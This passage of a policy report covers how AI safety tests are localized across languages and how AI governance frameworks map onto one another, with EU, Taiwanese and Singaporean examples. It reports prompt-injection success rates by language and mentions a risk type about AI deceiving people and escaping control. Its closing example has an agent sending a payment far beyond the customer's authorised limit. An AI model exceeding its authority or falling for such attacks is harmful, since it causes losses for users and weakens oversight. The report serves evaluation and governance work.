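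One way to judge a localized category is to compare which locally harmful cases each version covers. The adaptation loses any that only the original covers and gains any that only the local version covers. If both versions cover the same harmful cases, the adaptation has changed only the wording or examples. Suppose a fraud category covers fake banks and fake charities, and its local version covers fake banks and fake parcel deliveries. The local version gains parcel fraud, and it loses charity fraud if that does harm locally.

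### One set of prompts in ten languages

In the largest comparison here, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The tests date from the months before February 2025, so they are more useful as evidence about testing methods than about current models.

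The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, 251 from a set of prompt injection attacks, and 48 from a Japanese set on private and sensitive information. Some languages got only part of the set. The Cantonese version, for example, had 100 AILuminate prompts, all on intellectual property, and the 48 from the Japanese set.

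Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the gap was largest for prompt injection. In Japan's own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and attacks on the other succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. On privacy, however, English results were about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

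The institutes kept the five harm categories but had trouble applying their definition of "refusal". Their guidelines defined it as an outright refusal, such as "sorry I cannot help with that". Models answering in Farsi often explained the problem before declining, or answered a harmless question instead, so these safe answers might not count as refusals. The Canadian annotators suggest that this pattern reflects Farsi speakers' view that blunt refusals are impolite. During the exercise, the institutes also added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

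### Human and automated graders

A third language model also graded every answer. Its disagreement with the human graders exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement | An example or cause that annotators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The model missed many refusals and unacceptable answers |
| Telugu | 15.0% | It accepted steps for an unauthorised deepfake advertisement because the answer ended with a section on ethics |
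| Mandarin | 10.6% | It accepted an answer that leaked the first letter of a user's name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | It missed refusals that didn't come at the start |
| French | 8.3% | It disagreed mainly about refusals, and matched people on acceptability 97% of the time |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds |

The Japanese team's counts show how much the choice of grader matters. On the 400 AILuminate prompts, the automated grader accepted 90% of one model's answers, while people accepted 80%. For the other model, the figures were 97% and 93%. Across both models, people rejected 111 answers. The automated grader accepted 59 of these and never rejected an answer that people accepted. A country that used only the automated grader would therefore have rated the models as safer than a country that used people would have, even on the same answers.

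In Swahili, by contrast, the automated grader rejected some answers that people accepted. It also counted more refusals than people did. A single correction for all languages would therefore not work.

The human grades have weaknesses too. Most languages had few annotators, and the Japanese annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the automated grader had judged it. This may have drawn their grades towards the automated ones and hidden some of the disagreement between them. The guidelines also led to some doubtful grades. For example, they required the Cantonese annotator to accept an answer that helped with making fake news videos of a public figure, because it included a warning.

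### What direct translation missed

One English test prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and doesn't suggest a crime. A model that helps copy handwriting hasn't failed a test about forgery, so the Malay prompt no longer tests for the intended harm.

Translation errors can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model mishandles 20 of 100 English prompts, and a translator accidentally makes 10 of those 20 harmless. If the model answers everything else as before, its score rises from 80% to 90%.

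An accurately translated prompt can still be unsuitable where the law differs. The Cantonese team translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so an answer could reproduce the poem without infringing copyright there. Dropping that prompt from a Canadian test would be a mere change, because it doesn't test for a harm in Canada.

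Names also caused problems. The institutes told translators to leave proper names unchanged, which put English names into Farsi text and made the prompts harder for models to process. The Telugu team translated the Japanese privacy prompts from English, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu. In one case, a model garbled a Japanese pupil's name and school, then refused to reveal private information about the garbled identity. The refusal looked safe, but the model had not understood whom the question was about.

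Even well-translated prompts can fail to test a model in the intended language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The Cantonese results show what a Cantonese speaker would receive, but little about how safely the model writes Cantonese. Some Telugu answers were so incoherent that annotators could mark them harmless. The Telugu annotator argued that the safest answer would usually have been for the model to admit it didn't understand.

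Some harms appeared only in the local-language answer. When asked in English what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed guns, the model advised the user to avoid direct contact and call the authorities, but in Farsi it advised talking to the neighbour. The automated grader accepted the Farsi answer. In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't.

### Tests built for Singapore and its region

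Another approach starts from local speech. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench from Singlish comments in Singapore's web forums. Singlish is a local form of English mixed with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They rewrote some comments as requests to a chatbot and used language models to generate harder examples. They then translated all 1,341 texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

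They also wrote their own six categories: hateful content, sexual content, self-harm, insults, physical violence and all other misconduct. The last category has two levels, "not socially acceptable" and "illegal", so, unlike Taiwan's B3, it also covers harmful content that is legal.

Local knowledge can also prevent false alarms. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration, but most of the tested filters flagged the phrase as serious self-harm. Translation can cause the opposite problem, because many translation models soften insults or misread slang. Chua and colleagues therefore had language professionals choose or write 20 example translations per language to guide a language model in translating the rest.

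They tested 13 filters, which are programs that flag harmful text. The scores below are F1 scores (maximum 100), which are high only if a filter catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
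| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

Chua and colleagues attribute the weak results to a "localization blind spot", noting that WildGuard averages 47.3 on RabakBench, compared with 86.1 on English benchmarks. But WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish, so most of the drop comes from Malay and Tamil. Its larger problem seems to be that it hardly works in some languages, which a direct translation of an English test would probably also have revealed. The two best filters did well in all four languages, which suggests that a global product can handle local text.

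The comparison is also unfair to some products. Chua and colleagues chose part of the Singlish text because it had been misclassified by at least one of a group of five filters that included AWS's.

Three language models labelled the Singlish texts by majority vote. Their agreement with a panel of six human experts was substantial, with Cohen's kappas between 0.68 and 0.72. Chua and colleagues then applied the same labels to the translations, which assumes that an insult is equally offensive in Tamil and in Singlish.

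To compare the filters, they had to map each filter's categories to their own six. They matched "harassment" to insults, for example, and left out intellectual property and attempts to override instructions. They acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise, so their main score measures only whether a filter flagged a text under any of the mapped categories. This makes the filters easier to compare, but a filter that mistook hate speech for sexual content would still be scored as correct.

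*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages, with prompts that native speakers wrote or checked. It criticises RabakBench for using forum comments, which mostly show people talking to each other, not to a chatbot. The criticism is only partly fair, because RabakBench includes rewritten comments.

Singapore has also asked people across the region to look for problems themselves. In late 2024, over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. This kind of testing can find stereotypes missing from translated lists, but the results depend on who takes part and what they think to try.

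### Taiwan's three impact assessments

Taiwan adapted its risk categories by consulting experts. When the legislature passed the AI Basic Act, it also asked the government to assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender within three months. MODA and other agencies consulted about 30 experts, held meetings in February 2026 and published the results in March. All three assessments used the same 18 risk types, an early version of the July list, but nearly every type had a separate scenario for each subject.

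The scores below come from MODA's children's assessment, its gender assessment and its human rights assessment. Each combines likelihood and impact, out of 25.

| Risk type in March | Children | Gender | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's goals conflict with human values | Algorithms push content such as online games (18.06) | Pricing, recommendation and dating algorithms affect genders differently (13.68) | Systems pursue targets such as faster screening at people's expense (15.20) |
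| Fraud and deepfakes | Impersonation and sexual blackmail (18.62) | Fake intimate images (19.52) | Forged images and voices (18.60) |
| Use in cyberattacks | Fake messages from schools or game companies (16.61) | Messages for harassment and dating fraud (18.06) | Easier attacks on private data (19.11) |
| Damage to the value of human creative work | Weaker ability to learn independently (14.24) | Loss of original creative jobs (11.89) | Lower incomes for creators and less varied culture (15.71) |

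The first row shows both a gain and a loss. Its scenario for children describes a familiar problem that few parents would look for under "AI's goals". But the type's description is about AI that deceives people and escapes human control, and none of the three scenarios mentions this. A human rights scenario under another type covers AI that evades supervision, so the loss is partial. Still, the score of 18.06 measures something different from a foreign estimate of the risk of losing control of AI.

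The consultation also added local evidence. In a 2025 survey by Taiwan's Child Welfare League, cited by MODA, 46.5% of troubled teenagers who had sought help tended to turn to generative AI, compared with 41.1% to school counsellors and 30.4% to mental health professionals. These figures make overreliance on chatbots more concrete for a health ministry than the general category does. In the gender assessment, experts warned that people who fear being outed as gay may avoid an online help service if they don't trust it to protect their data. A general category for security holes includes data leaks but misses this effect on who seeks help.

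The experts also argued that gender bias depends so much on context that it is hard to divide into clear classes for an AI system to detect.

MODA relied mainly on experts rather than the people most affected, such as children and their carers, so ministries and specialists shaped the adaptation more than the public did. MODA warns against using the scores alone to compare risks between the three assessments. This is sensible because the scenarios differ so much, but it means that local adaptation made scores hard to compare even within one country.

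The July framework returned to a single list for everyone, without separate scenarios for children or gender, so an education ministry that wants the March scenarios has to look them up.

### Local fit and comparability

The institutes in the ten-language test disagreed about how far to localize. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, wanted future tests to account for regional law and culture. The Korean team wanted prompts general enough that results wouldn't depend too much on any one country. Both have good reasons, since a test of Canadian copyright law is of little use to a Korean regulator, but a general question about copyright may not reflect Canadian law.

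The Malay forgery prompt and the Cantonese copyright prompt show that direct translation often doesn't produce comparable results, which weakens the case for general prompts. Two countries can use the same numbered prompt and still test different things, and the shared number makes the difference easy to miss. Localization does give up some comparability, but less than it seems to, because some directly translated prompts weren't comparable in the first place.

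Adapting tests to local conditions makes it harder to compare a model's safety across countries or languages. If Singapore tests for Singlish insults and Taiwan for fake school messages, a model that scores 80% on the first test and 70% on the second is not necessarily safer in Singapore. A local regulator choosing a product can still compare several models on the same local test, which is probably what it needs most.

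*SEA-SafeguardBench* offers a compromise, with one part on safety topics common around the world and another on content specific to Southeast Asia. It pairs each prompt with an English version. A tester can use the common part to compare countries and the regional part to look for local harms. Native speakers still need to check that each prompt in the common part is a request for the same harmful thing in every language. Testers should report the two scores separately, because averaging them could hide a serious local failure behind good results on the common topics.

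## When conformity with one framework counts under another

A company that has tested its product for one country, or followed one framework, usually wants to know whether that work counts elsewhere. Suppose it sells software that ranks job applicants and has tested it for bias. A mapping from the framework it followed to another could help the company in four ways, which differ greatly in legal weight.

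The mapping can at least point the company to useful text to read next. For example, the NIST-hosted table for ISO/IEC 42001 links NIST's Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, to two ISO entries on impact assessment, one about individuals and groups and one about society.

A mapping can also let the company reuse evidence. The bias results can go into the impact assessment, as long as someone checks what else the assessment needs. For example, the results may show how often the software rejects women, but not what happens to rejected applicants who can't get an explanation.

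If a law accepts a framework as a defence, a company accused of breaking that law can escape liability by proving that it followed the framework. Colorado's original AI law accepted alignment with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as a defence, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes, until the state replaced that law in 2026. Such a law names frameworks but not the crosswalks between them, so a company that had followed AI Verify could have used a crosswalk to look for evidence that it met a named framework, but the crosswalk itself would not have counted as proof.

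The EU's presumption of conformity gives the most weight to conformity with another framework. Authorities must presume that a company following a particular standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must show why. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way.

| Document | Strongest effect in December 2026 | Main limit |
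|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks from NIST, Singapore, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance | Finding text and reusing evidence | Someone still has to compare the two documents |
| AI RMF | Reusing evidence | Colorado's defence no longer exists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Reusing evidence that an outside auditor has examined | No presumption under the EU AI Act |
| EN 18286, a European standard on quality management | Presumption of conformity | Covers only one part of the Act |
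| AI Verify | Reusing evidence | Self-assessment, with no pass mark |
| Taiwan's framework | Guiding regulators | No direct effect on firms |

### From the Commission's request to the presumption

EN 18286 gained its legal effect in five steps:

1. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, which was still a proposal, and they accepted. A timeline from the Council of the European Union dates this request to May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.
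2. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted the standard. National members then had 12 weeks to vote and comment, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen outside organisations, among them Europe's trade union confederation and its network of equality bodies, could comment too.
3. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.
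4. The Commission checked it against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a review of substance, which a standard passes only if it accurately reflects the law. The Commission then published a reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026.
5. From that day, Article 40 of the Act gave the presumption to providers who follow the standard, as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements.

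The process took almost three and a half years. To speed it up, the standards bodies had dropped a safeguard, the requirement that members vote on a draft again after the committee has dealt with their comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard could skip this formal vote if the first one went well, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition.

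CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. But under it, even if an equality body points out that a draft does not cover a kind of discrimination, the first edition can still be published with that gap and gain the presumption of conformity, unless the Commission notices the problem in its own review.

Outsiders have also found the drafting hard to follow. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up one from people who had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

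### One cited standard

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should run a quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its AI systems. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects of later standards. The Commission does not appear to have cited any of these standards by early December 2026.

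The company with the hiring software can therefore gain a presumption that its quality management is in order. The presumption doesn't cover whether its training data are suitable, whether people can oversee the software properly or whether the rankings are accurate. Good procedures make these things more likely, but the company has to demonstrate them separately.

When CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 in July, it called the standard harmonised about eleven weeks too early. A provider that adopted the standard in August had a sound text to work from, but no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in October.

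The "EN" prefix doesn't show whether a standard creates a presumption of conformity under the Act either, because all European standards have it. Europe now has two standards for managing AI inside an organisation, EN 18286 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and only EN 18286 creates the presumption. A crosswalk between them could help a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 identify which documents to reuse, but the firm would still have to follow EN 18286 itself to gain the presumption.

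The wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management. Its main sentence on high-risk systems refers to the technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, while Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, added a paragraph that refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. Lawmakers evidently assumed that the presumption covers quality management, and the Commission's citation of EN 18286 relies on the same reading, but no court has yet had to confirm it.

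The missing standards also affect who may check a product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside body, if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission adopts in their place, that cover all the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 alone is not enough, so manufacturers need the later standards or such specifications before they can assess these products themselves.

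### The postponed duties

The delay in writing standards was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Kind of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

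Lawmakers said they made the change because standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would supervise firms were all late. But the new dates don't depend on any of these being ready. The law requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time". If the risk management standard is still missing in December 2027, the hiring-software company will have to comply without it and without the presumption of conformity it would have brought.

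A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Providers who expect to struggle without a standard therefore have a reason to launch early and leave the design unchanged.

### Why existing ISO standards were not enough

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, found existing international standards useful but insufficient for the Act, though citing them could have saved the EU time. ISO's approach to risk starts from an organisation's objectives rather than the harm a system could do to people. The Centre also wanted requirements that apply to the system itself and are precise enough to check.

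The difference affects what a firm may do about a risk. In the AI RMF, whose definition of risk comes from ISO's, responses include "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" it. Suppose the hiring-software company expects discrimination claims of $200,000 a year and buys insurance that covers 90% of their cost. Its expected loss falls to $20,000, which may be well within its tolerance, but the software still rejects the same applicants. This wouldn't count as risk management under Article 9 of the Act, which requires a provider to first remove or reduce the danger through the system's design, as far as technically feasible.

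This picture is somewhat unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm that took the standard's impact assessment seriously would identify the effects on rejected applicants. But the standard leaves firms much freedom to decide how much harm is acceptable, and a regulator needs requirements that don't vary with each firm's objectives.

Europe wrote EN 18286 for the same reason, even though ISO/IEC 42001 was already available. According to adamleonsmith, "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product safety law. A firm with an ISO system can probably keep its staff training, supplier checks and document controls. But it would have to add a strategy for meeting the Act and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and connect both to each high-risk system it sells.

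*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* gives a hypothetical example of how far such reuse might go. A hospital tool decides which scans a radiologist should look at first, and a single risk exercise produces the file for Article 9, the outputs for NIST's map and measure functions, and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005. This is plausible because all three require much the same facts about patients, errors and delays. The tool's provider would still need to check that the shared file covers the Act's narrower questions, such as whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable.

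### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A certificate shows that an outside body has audited a firm's management system for AI and found that it meets the standard. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A certificate shows more than following the AI RMF, for which nobody issues certificates, or ticking boxes in AI Verify.

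How much a certificate means depends on the scope and controls the firm chooses. A bank could certify the department that builds its customer-service chatbot but not the one that runs its mortgage model, and a borrower who saw the certificate might wrongly assume it covered the mortgage model. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, and the firm writes a Statement of Applicability explaining which of them it applies. Two certified firms can therefore have different controls in place, and a customer who wants to compare them should ask for both statements.

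An auditor checks whether the firm has a process for testing its models and follows it, so the certificate doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or secure. A model that did badly in testing could still be on sale if the firm recorded the result and decided to accept the risk.

It also does not show conformity with the AI Act. Dhiman calls confusing the two a "category error with liability consequences". The confusion could arise because a certificate from January 2026 may remain valid until January 2029, after both sets of high-risk duties have begun, even if no one has compared the firm's systems with the Act.

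Crosswalks make the certificate look broader than it is. Microsoft's table lists an ISO counterpart for every subcategory of the AI RMF, so a certified firm might tell American customers that it also meets the AI RMF, although the auditor didn't examine that claim. For Measure 2.11, the auditor would have looked for an impact assessment and could have accepted one that discussed bias without measuring it.

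### Equivalence written into EU law

Lawmakers can decide for themselves that compliance with one set of rules counts under another. The Digital Omnibus does this, or confirms it, in several places:

| What the firm has done | Where it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Met the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products | The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness, also in Article 15, remain |
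| Assessed the effects on data protection | The fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out | The deployer may copy or cite only the relevant parts |
| Complied with a product law that protects people at least as well | Particular duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 | The Commission must first specify which, by 2 August 2027 |
| Followed a harmonised standard for the AI Act | Matching safety requirements in the EU's machinery law | Only until machinery has its own AI standards |

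Each of these provisions has a direction, a condition and a limit, which most crosswalks leave out. A bank that has assessed how its mortgage model uses personal data can refer to that work when it considers applicants' fundamental rights, but it still has to write the second assessment, because a model can discriminate without misusing any data. The rule on product laws compares how well two laws protect people, not how similar their wording is, so it is a functional comparison in the terms of NIST's guide to mappings.

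The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help a firm comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A maker of medical devices could then follow one standard and be presumed to comply with both laws. This is the saving that crosswalk makers hope for, with legal force behind it. However, the standards bodies are still behind on the simpler standards that these joint ones would build on.

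Codes of practice have a weaker effect. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate. But the Omnibus says the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Following a code therefore gives a provider a good argument that it complies, but the regulator can still reject that argument.

All of these links are between EU documents. Lawmakers control both documents in each link, so they could define the links precisely. None of them gives the AI RMF, AI Verify or Taiwan's framework any effect under the AI Act.

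### Singapore and Taiwan

AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can't report that it has "met" AI Verify. An EU regulator or an ISO auditor would have no result to accept and would have to look at the underlying records.

Those records can still be useful. If the hiring-software company used AI Verify to compare its error rates for men and women, the figures could support its technical documentation in the EU, as long as it tested the version it sells there on applicants like those the software will rank. A company that had only ticked "yes" beside the fairness processes would have no results to reuse. Because AI Verify sets no pass mark, its reports are also hard to mistake for permission to sell.

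In Taiwan, whether conformity with another framework counts is mostly still undecided. MODA's framework applies to firms only through later sectoral rules, so a firm can't conform to the framework itself, and no foreign certificate can substitute for conformity with it.

Sectoral authorities could choose any of the four effects when they write their rules. Suppose the labour ministry regulates hiring software. It could recommend ISO/IEC 42001 as reading, much as MODA already suggests, or accept an ISO audit report as part of a firm's file. It could also let a certified firm use its certificate as a defence, or presume that the firm complies, if the legislature gave it the power. A financial regulator might choose differently for credit scoring, and a supplier to both industries would then hold a certificate that counted for more in one than in the other.

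## Who answers for a risk after the mapping

Taiwan's sectoral authorities still have to decide how much weight to give a foreign certificate and who is liable when high-risk AI causes harm. Crosswalks can obscure the question of liability, because a row may match one party's duty to a different party's.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that the AI governance literature takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist.

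Bovens treats possible consequences as essential to accountability, because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences needn't be fines or come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Accountability in this sense requires more than openness. A firm that posts its OWASP coverage score online is transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine the score. AI Verify comes closer if a customer asks for the report, questions it and can buy elsewhere. Bovens accepts voluntary audits as a self-imposed obligation, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes customers who refuse to work with a developer as a kind of forum.

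Under *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, accountability exists only when five elements are present: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. A crosswalk affects the standards most directly. If an auditor checks the matched control instead of the original, the firm has to meet a different standard.

### The roles in each framework

| Framework | Roles | Who has most of the work |
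|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider, deployer, importer, distributor and others | The provider, for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority | The organisation that adopts the standard |
| AI RMF | "AI actors", grouped by tasks such as design, deployment and testing | The organisation that uses the framework |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Model developer, platform provider, system provider or app developer, tooling provider, deployer, end user | The deployer |
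| Taiwan's framework | Sectoral authority, which lists developers, deployers, users and affected people and may regulate firms | The sectoral authority |

The Singaporean roles come from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* lists the ISO roles.

"Provider" is the easiest role to mismatch. In the EU it usually means the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. ISO calls an organisation that designs and develops AI a producer, while an ISO provider may do no more than offer a service that uses AI. Singapore distinguishes three sorts of provider. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) uses the word for the company behind the underlying model. A crosswalk that matched these roles by name would assign some duties to the wrong firm.

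Other roles have no counterpart. Singapore's list has no importer or distributor, and the AI Act has no separate role for a tooling provider, such as a company that connects an agent to a payment network. ISO's "AI subject" is a person whom a system affects, such as a rejected job applicant who neither deploys nor uses the hiring software. Singapore's diagram omits this role, though IMDA calls the diagram simplified.

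Taiwan's sectoral authority is the hardest role to match. ISO's "relevant authority" and the EU's market surveillance authorities deal with firms under existing rules, but a Taiwanese authority may first have to write the rules. A crosswalk from Taiwan's type A7, on discrimination, to a fairness control in AI Verify would therefore link a ministry's task to a company's.

### Three premises and a conclusion

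The case that crosswalks weaken accountability rests on three premises:

1. Accountability needs an identified party and a duty that someone can test.
2. A crosswalk can change the party or the duty without marking the change.
3. People rely on the table and don't read the source texts.

If all three hold, some duties will end up with nobody answering for them.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require a precise duty. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a failure that broke no written rule. But vague duties are easier to evade. Taiwan's principle of accountability (問責) doesn't identify who bears responsibility, so a bank and its software supplier could each blame the other. The premise also leaves out the forum, the body to which someone must answer. A firm can have a named owner for every control without ever having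 to explain itself to anyone outside.

Mapping frameworks to each other can obscure whom a measure protects or who has to carry it out. IMDA's crosswalk matches an action that protects workers from disturbing material with a process that protects the public from a model's output. Dhiman warns against flattening the frameworks, but one row of the mapping in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* puts "Provider/deployer duties" in the same cell as Article 17, on quality management, which applies to providers. A bank that only buys AI can't tell from that row that its supplier has to run the quality management system.

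Dhiman's credit-scoring example has a similar gap. It lists duties on documentation, oversight, logging and incident reporting for a system that a financial institution deploys, but doesn't divide them between the institution and its supplier. An institution that built the model itself has the supplier's duties as well as its own, but if it bought the model, the supplier must write the technical documentation, and the institution needs to know this before it signs the contract.

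There is much less evidence for the third premise. Dhiman's argument is based on comparing documents, whereas audit files, enforcement decisions or surveys of compliance staff could show how often people consult only the table. Dhiman says practitioners' crosswalks imply the frameworks are largely interchangeable, but that doesn't establish how people use the tables.

Dhiman's description of firms is partly evidence against this. Security teams may pursue ISO/IEC 42001, engineers may adopt the AI RMF, and lawyers may interpret the AI Act in isolation. This duplicates work and leaves ownership unclear, but lawyers who read the Act aren't relying on a crosswalk. A small supplier without a lawyer seems more likely to rely on a crosswalk.

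Under the AI Act, a duty still belongs to the provider or deployer even if every crosswalk leaves it out, but the firm may learn of the duty only after something has gone wrong. A voluntary framework has no regulator to find the omission later, so a suggestion left out of the crosswalk may be forgotten. In Taiwan, a firm may have no AI-specific duty until its sectoral authority writes one.

*No One to Blame* (2026) describes two ways accountability for AI can fail. So many actors may share it that none is answerable, or it may fall on an actor that can't meaningfully bear it. A crosswalk that doesn't mark roles could contribute to either failure, but even a perfect one wouldn't remove other causes, such as long supply chains and autonomous software.

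### An unauthorised payment

MODA's table of serious harms includes an AI agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions and causes major losses. This is the property example under type B6, which covers agents acting outside their authority.

Suppose a bank in Taipei offers its customers an agent that pays bills. A software company built the agent on an American company's model. One customer authorizes payments of up to NT$20,000, but the agent misreads an invoice and sends NT$600,000 to a stranger.

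In Taiwan, the sectoral authority is the financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC). Under MODA's four steps, the FSC would probably mark B6 "yes" and find possible serious harm to property, which would make the application high-risk. Two articles of the AI Basic Act would then apply.

Article 5 requires clear precautions or warnings on products and systems that the authority, in consultation with MODA, has found to be high-risk. The article doesn't specify who must display them. Under MODA's framework, the authority requires the businesses it regulates, here the bank, to do so. But the framework omits the consultation with MODA, so an official who follows only the framework could miss a step that the Act requires.

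Article 17 requires the government to make clear who is responsible for high-risk applications and under what conditions they are liable, and to set up a mechanism for remedy, compensation or insurance. The FSC might, for instance, want the bank to repay the customer first and then claim the money from the software company. Article 17 doesn't specify which rule to use, and the FSC may need new legislation to bind a software company that it doesn't regulate.

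Research that hasn't reached actual use is exempt from Article 17. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) summarises this as freeing developers from a duty to compensate during research and development. The summary leaves out that the article puts the duty on the government, and that the exemption ends when a developer tests the system in a real environment. If the bank tried the agent on 200 real customers, Article 17 would cover the trial.

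The FSC already has guidelines on AI in finance, issued in June 2024, which, according to 邱, cover risk assessment and the supervision of outside suppliers. The Act requires new rules to be in place by January 2028. Until they are, under Article 18, the central sectoral authority interprets the Act together with the National Science and Technology Council where existing rules don't cover an issue. A customer who lost money today would mostly depend on the contract with the bank and on general civil, consumer and banking law.

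**Singapore.** IMDA's framework is more direct about accountability. The organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee the agents remain accountable for what the agents do. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the digital development ministry (MDDI), gives payments as an example of what agents can do and unauthorised actions as an example of the resulting risks.

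A Singaporean bank that followed the framework would give the agent only the permissions it needs and require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as payments. Ideally, it would enforce the customer's limit in the payment software, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. It would also give the agent its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that investigators could trace the transfer. Who repays the customer depends on contracts and other Singaporean law, not on the framework.

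*Final Authority in AI Governance* also argues for putting these duties on the deployer. The bank can know which recipients it has approved and who may grant an exception, while the company behind the model can't reliably know either. But the bank may not be able to see why the model misread the invoice, so IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for disclosures and logs, and to restrict the agent or look for another product if they can't get them.

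Human approval can also shift blame unfairly. *Where Accountability Lives* cites the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. If the bank shows a customer 40 approval requests a day, the customer may approve the NT$600,000 transfer out of habit. IMDA recommends keeping requests short and clear about the risk, and monitoring how often and how quickly people override the agent.

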